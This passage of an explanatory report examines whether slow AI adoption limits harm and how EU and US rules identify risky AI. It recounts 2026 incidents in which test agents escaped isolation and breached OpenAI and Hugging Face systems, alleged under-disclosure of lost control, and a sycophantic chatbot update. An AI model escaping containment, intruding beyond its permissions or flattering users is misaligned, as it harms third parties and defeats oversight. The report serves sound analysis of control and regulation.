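Narayanan and Kapoor's answer to figures like the lawyers' 79% is that having access to AI, or using it occasionally, isn't diffusion. They think generative AI may have spread much more slowly than personal computers did, depending on the measure. Generative AI reached 40% of American adults within two years of its first mass-market release, compared with 20% in three years for computers. But computers cost far more, and these figures don't measure how many hours people used each technology.

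*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* also dismisses a popular chart showing that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months. Curious people can try an app in that time, but they can't reorganise their work around it. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the number of users had apparently only doubled a year later.

A scholar of technology studies takes a similar view in a November talk, *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (How to Think About Technology, 2026). The talk draws on decades of sociological research suggesting that people learn from early adopters and that most wait until a tool is obviously useful.

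The distinction between access and diffusion is useful for understanding economic effects, because productivity depends on how much work changes in total. A lawyer who opens a chatbot once a month hardly affects productivity, but can cause harm with a single use by filing a brief full of invented cases. The distinction still matters for harm because most tasks are routine, even in high-risk professions, so far fewer people are exposed to a dangerous error than the adoption figures suggest.

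Sarma and colleagues use the term "economic skeptics" for people who doubt that AI will transform the economy quickly, even if they expect very capable AI soon. Such a person could, without contradiction, expect some harms to grow fast even while productivity grows slowly.

### How far do the sceptics take the argument?

Narayanan and Kapoor base their views on safety mainly on human control of AI systems rather than on slow diffusion. They argue that people can keep control through measures such as monitoring, limited permissions and automatic shut-offs, even if nobody can guarantee that a model's goals match its developer's. Their economic argument is that better models won't remove the obstacles to diffusion. In their guide, they explain that the two arguments are largely different, so a reader can accept one without the other.

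Narayanan and Kapoor applied this distinction to misuse in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute on 21 May 2026. They were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who agrees that AI will change jobs slowly but thinks its dangers may justify extraordinary measures, such as stopping companies from selling some products. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt a technology, so their opposition to such measures does not rest on slow adoption.

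Their view of misuse also rests on the balance of offence and defence (whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more) and on resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the user wants to sell shoes or steal passwords. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore put more trust in email filters, secure browsers and staff training, which also work against fraudulent emails that people write themselves.

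Their view has some historical support. For years, anyone has been able to download free tools that find security flaws on a scale no person could match, and defenders have used them to repair their own systems. But Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the internet's early years were rough. Malicious programs spread from computer to computer, and 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites. They don't expect AI's arrival to go smoothly by default, and they think schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies will be at real risk.

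Resilience also depends on the same slow institutions. Schools and hospitals have to pay for better defences, install them and train people to use them. Narayanan and Kapoor write that this takes cooperation among many organisations, and that the American government's record on it is underwhelming.

Slow institutions can make the harm from misuse worse because they take longer to strengthen their defences. Suppose attackers start using a new AI tool in January. A bank strengthens its defences by February, but a small hospital needs until the following January. The hospital is exposed for a year, even if it has never adopted AI.

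Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions on models would gain only a few months, because open-weight models soon catch up with the best ones. But in the conversation with Cotra, Narayanan said he would consider slowing AI development if attackers in cybersecurity benefited more than defenders as models improved. He would take that as a sign that some level of capability was too dangerous to pass without new precautions. At the time, he thought cybersecurity was in fairly good shape. He was much more worried about pandemics, because he considered the world badly prepared for them even without AI.

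### Which harms have to wait for institutions?

| Harm | Must an institution adopt AI first? | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents in systems such as drug-ordering software | Mostly yes | An institution connects the system and gives it authority |
| Misuse, such as fraudulent emails | No | An attacker gets access to a capable model |
| Errors in professionals' private use | No | A doctor or lawyer trusts a wrong answer |
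| Flaws in AI-written code | No | A company ships the code and its customers install it |
| Harmful acts by autonomous agents | No | Somebody runs the agents, perhaps only to test them |

Accidents mostly have to wait until an institution adopts AI, but not always, because AI sometimes arrives inside equipment the institution already owns. Flaws in code can also be slow to arrive, since a water company may update its pump controllers only once a year, but that delay depends on how the company handles software updates, not on its attitude to AI.

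Autonomous agents are the hardest case for the argument because they can cause harm before anyone outside the developer has used them, as happened in 2026.

### The agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It ran them as agents in an environment that it had tried to isolate from the internet, and it switched off some safeguards to measure their full abilities. The agents got out and broke into OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI describes the attack as an unintended by-product of the models' attempts to solve the test.

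Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026) reports estimates by METR, which evaluates AI models. About 1,200 initially separate agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The numbers are uncertain because the logs missed some activity and METR used other AI agents to help read them.

The known damage was limited. The agents were active inside Hugging Face for about two and a half days, according to the International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Hugging Face said they accessed five customer datasets but didn't affect its other customer-facing models, datasets or software packages. OpenAI said the incident didn't affect customer data or commercial services, according to Sài Gòn Giải Phóng's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*. OpenAI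 was presumably referring to its own customers.

More than 18 million developers, researchers and creators use Hugging Face, according to Nvidia, which has agreed to buy it. If the agents had tampered with software these users download, the harm could have spread much further.

OpenAI has called the July breach a warning shot. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, still thinks the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI is close to zero. One limited breach can neither confirm nor refute his personal estimate.

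GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the attack, but the model mainly responsible was an internal research model that the public couldn't use and no customer had integrated. Hugging Face was exposed because agents could reach its systems over the internet, whether or not it used OpenAI's models.

On 16 November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the breach. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had disclosed only 27 of these incidents. The complaint also alleges incidents involving Australian government websites, RubyGems (a public store of shared code) and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. No court has tested these claims, and a loss of control doesn't always mean a successful attack.

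Other AI companies have had similar incidents. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, which relays an October report by *Fortune*, reports more than 100 incidents across the major developers. This count is second-hand and may use a different definition from the complaint's.

Narayanan and Kapoor write that risks arise when AI is deployed, not when it is developed, but the July breach happened during development. They could reply that testing a model counts as deploying it, which would preserve that claim. But their claim that deployment is slow would then not hold for AI companies, which can start using a new model as soon as it is ready.

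The breach fits other parts of their view better. OpenAI found that the safeguards in its public products would have identified the agents' behaviour as unsafe, so controls outside the model can help if a company leaves them on. Narayanan had also told Cotra that people should assume every model can escape, and that safety shouldn't depend on escape being difficult.

Such controls work only if people respond quickly. According to the complaint, another OpenAI agent got out of its isolated environment during a training run on 20 September. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before a person intervened.

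### A narrower version of the argument

The argument holds for accidents inside institutions, where the number of people exposed can't grow faster than institutions give AI authority. If 20 hospitals connect the ordering software each year, a flaw in it can harm patients at no more than 20 hospitals in the first year and 100 in the fifth. This protection matters because many of the worst accidents require a system that can act on patients or machinery.

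However, slow adoption doesn't slow the accident itself. A bad update in the fifth year could reach all 100 hospitals within an hour. CrowdStrike took years to win its customers, but its faulty file crashed their computers in one morning. Slow adoption also doesn't ensure that anyone finds a flaw early. Epic's sepsis model was in use for about four years before the Michigan team published its test.

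Regulators don't always act before harm occurs either. Narayanan and Kapoor mention the Flash Crash of May 2010, when American share prices plunged and mostly recovered in about half an hour. Automated high-speed trading is a suspected cause. Finance was already heavily regulated, but trading firms had let software buy and sell faster than people could follow. Regulators introduced new curbs, such as automatic trading halts, only after the crash.

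Narayanan and Kapoor also describe an exception of their own. If one company's AI agent controlled almost every consumer device and misbehaved, it could destroy data on a catastrophic scale. The agent would have enormous reach and great integration depth even if no hospital or ministry had adopted it. They consider such a concentration of power a bigger problem than the possible accident, and it is one reason they want control of AI to stay decentralised.

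### What if slow adopters all switch at once?

Slow adoption can also be uneven. Suppose 1,000 hospitals adopt the ordering software over ten years, and the flaw takes a year of use to find. If 100 hospitals switch each year, the flaw affects 100 hospitals before anyone finds it. If none switch for eight years and then 500 switch in each of the last two, the flaw affects 500, even though adoption still takes ten years.

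Nobody knows whether hospitals will behave like this, but there are reasons to expect some of them to adopt AI at the same time. If most people wait until a tool is obviously useful, many of them will be waiting for the same evidence. A regulator might approve a type of software, or a supplier might add it to a record system that hundreds of hospitals already have. AI companies are also making adoption easier. OpenAI, for example, sends engineers to help customers such as the farm machinery maker John Deere use its models.

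A single decision at the top can also switch much of an organisation within months, as the Pentagon's launch of GenAI.mil did.

Competition could have a similar effect. Narayanan agrees with Cotra that running a company without AI will probably become as impractical as running one without the internet, though he expects this to take decades and isn't sure it's a safety risk. But he and Kapoor think that when a system requires a person to approve every AI decision, the approval usually becomes a formality or a less safe rival outcompetes the system. Organisations that adopt AI under competitive pressure may therefore give it more authority than they planned.

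Waiting also has advantages. A hospital that adopts the software in the ninth year gets a more mature product and, if other hospitals have gone first, can learn from their mistakes. If 20 hospitals had connected the software in the seventh year, they would probably have found the flaw before the other 980 switched.

A faulty update in the eleventh year could still reach all 1,000 hospitals at once. By then, few staff might remember how to order drugs by hand, and no hospital could take the others' patients.

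## Do regulators count users or uses?

If one faulty update to a piece of software could stop 1,000 hospitals at once, regulators would want to identify that software before it failed. Some existing laws base supervision on how many users a product has, and others on a list of uses that could do serious harm. Financial regulators also consider how many firms depend on the same supplier.

### The 45 million threshold

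The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) puts extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. Search engines must publish their EU user numbers every six months, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*.

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine", the first AI chatbot to get this status. According to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the extra duties. It must assess and reduce the service's risks, including those to minors, elections, public security and users' mental and physical well-being. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* adds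 that an outside auditor must check the service every year, that approved researchers can request data, and that fines can reach 6% of global annual revenue.

ChatGPT is far above the threshold. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* reports an average of 185.6 million monthly EU users in the six months to 30 September 2026, up from 159.1 million in the six months to March. The count leaves out many people because it includes only those who used ChatGPT's web search.

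The focus on search also makes it unclear how much of ChatGPT the DSA covers. Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* quotes the Commission as calling ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that can answer by searching the web. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, uses reporting by Politico to illustrate this. The extra duties should apply if a user asks ChatGPT to name the candidates in a local election, but may not apply if the user then discusses with it whom to vote for.

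But the DSA also requires companies to assess "related systems". In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) say the chat function is arguably one. They add that even if it isn't, the Commission can examine how the underlying model selects, ranks and cites information.

A company that decides for itself what to assess can leave out a harmful system. The social media platform X has far more than 45 million users in the EU and has published three yearly risk reports. None assessed the chatbot Grok, although X's users could ask it to alter photos of real people. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, reports that users generated at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse with Grok. She argues that X should have assessed Grok because it was either part of X or a related system. The Commission is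 still investigating.

Other companies have interpreted the same duty more broadly. Google's latest report includes risks from people using AI when they are thinking about suicide and from unhealthy relationships with chatbots (Scott and Jahangir, 2026, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*).

### Business users and computing power

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for AI models and AI systems. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) explains that a model becomes part of a system when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. In the heart drug example, the language model is the model and the hospital's ordering software is the system.

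The strictest rules for models apply to general-purpose ones that pose "systemic risk". A model falls into this category if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The Act presumes this if the developer used more than 10²⁵ floating point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic, to train the model. The Commission can also place a model in this category by deciding that it has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact, based on criteria in Annex XIII of the Act.

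*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, quotes two criteria from Annex XIII of the EU AI Act that concern users. The first is whether the model has a high impact on the EU's internal market because of its reach, which the Act presumes once the developer has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The second is the number of registered end-users, for which the annex sets no threshold.

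The number of business users is a poor measure of integration depth. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market if 10,000 cafés use it to write their menus, but not if 200 hospitals use it to order drugs. The Commission could still designate the hospitals' model for other reasons. The criteria also include a model's autonomy and the tools it can use, which are better indicators of what it could do in a hospital but don't show whether any hospital lets it.

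Lawyers disagree about whether reach alone is enough for a general-purpose AI model to count as posing systemic risk. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* says that a model should count if it has high-impact capabilities "or significant impact on the internal market due to its reach". However, recitals only help courts interpret a law. The binding definition describes systemic risk as "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models, and *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) concludes from this that such capabilities are necessary. On that reading, the Commission couldn't designate a model that lacked them, however many people used it.

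The Commission has some freedom to designate models that fall below the computing threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate ESM3, a biological model below the threshold, because it could help with some steps towards a biological weapon. This argument is based on what the model can do, not on how many people use it.

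Röttger and colleagues want reach to count as well, because a slight political or cultural bias can matter if millions of people encounter it. They expect such harm to be less severe than the worst that a very capable model could do, but think it is almost certainly happening already. Their analysis focuses on gradual changes in what people believe, so it is of little use for assessing a flaw that gravely harms a small share of users, such as bad replies to suicidal people. Their study also excludes the use of models in health care, finance and infrastructure.

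A developer whose model poses systemic risk must have outside experts test it, and must monitor it after release and report serious incidents. These duties apply whether the model runs in a chatbot or a bank. But ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that in November the Commission had to ask OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents their agents had caused, and which had happened in Europe. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents, but she had learned of some from the press. She also said companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing.

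### Lists of dangerous uses

The AI Act considers what people will use a system for. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) describes two ways a system can count as high-risk. It can be part of a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a medical device, or have one of the uses listed in Annex III. These uses include choosing job applicants, deciding who gets credit, ranking emergency patients by urgency, and keeping water and power supplies safe.

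Makers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check their training data, keep logs and allow for human oversight. These basic duties are the same whether one hospital uses the system or 1,000 do.

These duties don't apply yet. The EU postponed them in July 2026, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. They will apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, a delay of a year.

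A maker can also argue that its system isn't high-risk even though its use is on the list, for example because the system performs only a narrow procedural task. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* points out that the Commission hasn't provided a specific method for calculating risk. American agencies have made similar judgements about which of their uses are high-impact.

The American high-impact category depends more directly on how much authority the AI has, because its output has to be the principal basis for a decision or action. Agencies must test such a system before using it, monitor it, and give people a way to appeal. The rules bind only federal agencies, so they apply to a hospital run by the Department of Veterans Affairs but not to a private hospital that uses the same software.

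Lists of uses also leave out uses that the maker never intended. The AI Act generally classifies a system by the purpose its maker gives it. If OpenAI offers ChatGPT as a general assistant, ChatGPT doesn't become a high-risk medical system because a doctor looks up a dose on her phone. But a hospital that officially connected a chatbot to its drug orders could count as the system's maker, because the Act can treat an organisation that way if it gives a system a new high-risk purpose.

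### Suppliers that banks can't easily replace

Financial regulators identify dangerous software another way, by looking for suppliers whose failure would disrupt many firms at once. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. It lets regulators designate a technology supplier as critical based on how many financial firms rely on it, how important those firms are, whether they use it for essential work, and how hard it would be to replace.

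The regulators published their first list of 19 critical suppliers in November 2025. It included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Google and Microsoft also develop AI models, but they are on the list as suppliers of technology services in general.

Britain has a similar regime for "critical third parties", which also began in January 2025. The Treasury can designate a supplier if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Treasury considers how essential the supplier's services are and how many firms use them, and the financial regulators also look at how easily firms could switch. A year later the Treasury had designated no suppliers, and a House of Commons committee was urging it to start with the main AI and cloud companies.

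These regimes come closest to measuring the risk of correlated failure. They would treat one supplier serving 200 banks very differently from 200 suppliers serving one bank each, even if the banks all used AI for the same task. If a bank uses OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud, regulators already supervise part of that chain. But the rules mainly cover outages, cyberattacks and recovery, so regulators may not see a model that keeps running while wrongly refusing loans as a supplier failure.

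Both regimes also cover only finance. No hospital regulator could use them to find out that 1,000 hospitals rely on the same ordering software.

### Three flaws under these rules

Suppose all these rules are fully in force and three flaws appear. One makes a consumer chatbot sycophantic, one makes a hospital model miss sick patients, and one is a vulnerability that a coding agent has put into a shared library.

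| Flaw | Rules that count users | Rules that list uses | Rules on dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic chatbot | Apply to ChatGPT, but perhaps not to all its conversations | Mostly don't apply to ordinary chat | Don't apply |
| Faulty hospital model | Don't apply if only hospitals use it | Apply in the EU and in American federal hospitals | Don't apply outside finance |
| Insecure code in a library | Count the coding agent's users, not the library's | Don't apply to ordinary code | Apply only to designated suppliers, which may use the library |

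The DSA could help with the chatbot, because it requires a risk assessment at least once a year and before a company launches a feature likely to have a critical impact on the risks. OpenAI released and withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update within about five days, so a yearly assessment could easily have come too early or too late. The update would have needed its own assessment only if it counted as such a feature, and OpenAI had considered it safe to launch. A good assessment the year before might still have led OpenAI to test for flattery.

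A chatbot with 10 million European users could have the same flaw without reaching the DSA's threshold. The AI Act might still apply to its model, but the required tests would find the flaw only if someone thought to look for it.

Lists of regulated uses are meant to cover systems like the hospital model. In the EU, software that helps doctors diagnose patients generally counts as a medical device, and if an independent body has to approve the device, its AI is classed as high-risk. The maker would then have to show that the model works and monitor it afterwards. Even so, the flaw could have reached patients unnoticed. Epic's sepsis model had done well in the company's own validation, so an assessor who accepted those results would have approved it. To find the flaw, the assessor would have had to check how well the model worked before doctors suspected sepsis.

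None of the rules would reliably catch the insecure library code in advance. A water company's pump controller isn't an AI system just because an AI wrote some of its software, so the AI Act's rules on water supplies don't cover it. The coding agent isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses either, and *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) notes that AI systems outside the Act's categories "remain mostly unregulated". If the agent runs on one of the most capable models, the model's developer has duties, but they don't include checking every function that customers publish.

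Counting the coding agent's users wouldn't help much, because far more people may depend on the library than use the agent.

Ordinary product security law is more useful here because it applies no matter who or what wrote the code. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers of connected products to check the components they use, including open-source ones, and to fix vulnerabilities. Most of its duties apply from December 2027. The maker of the pump controllers would then be responsible for the missing length check even if it didn't know an AI was involved. But it could overlook the flaw, and the water companies would still have to install the fix.
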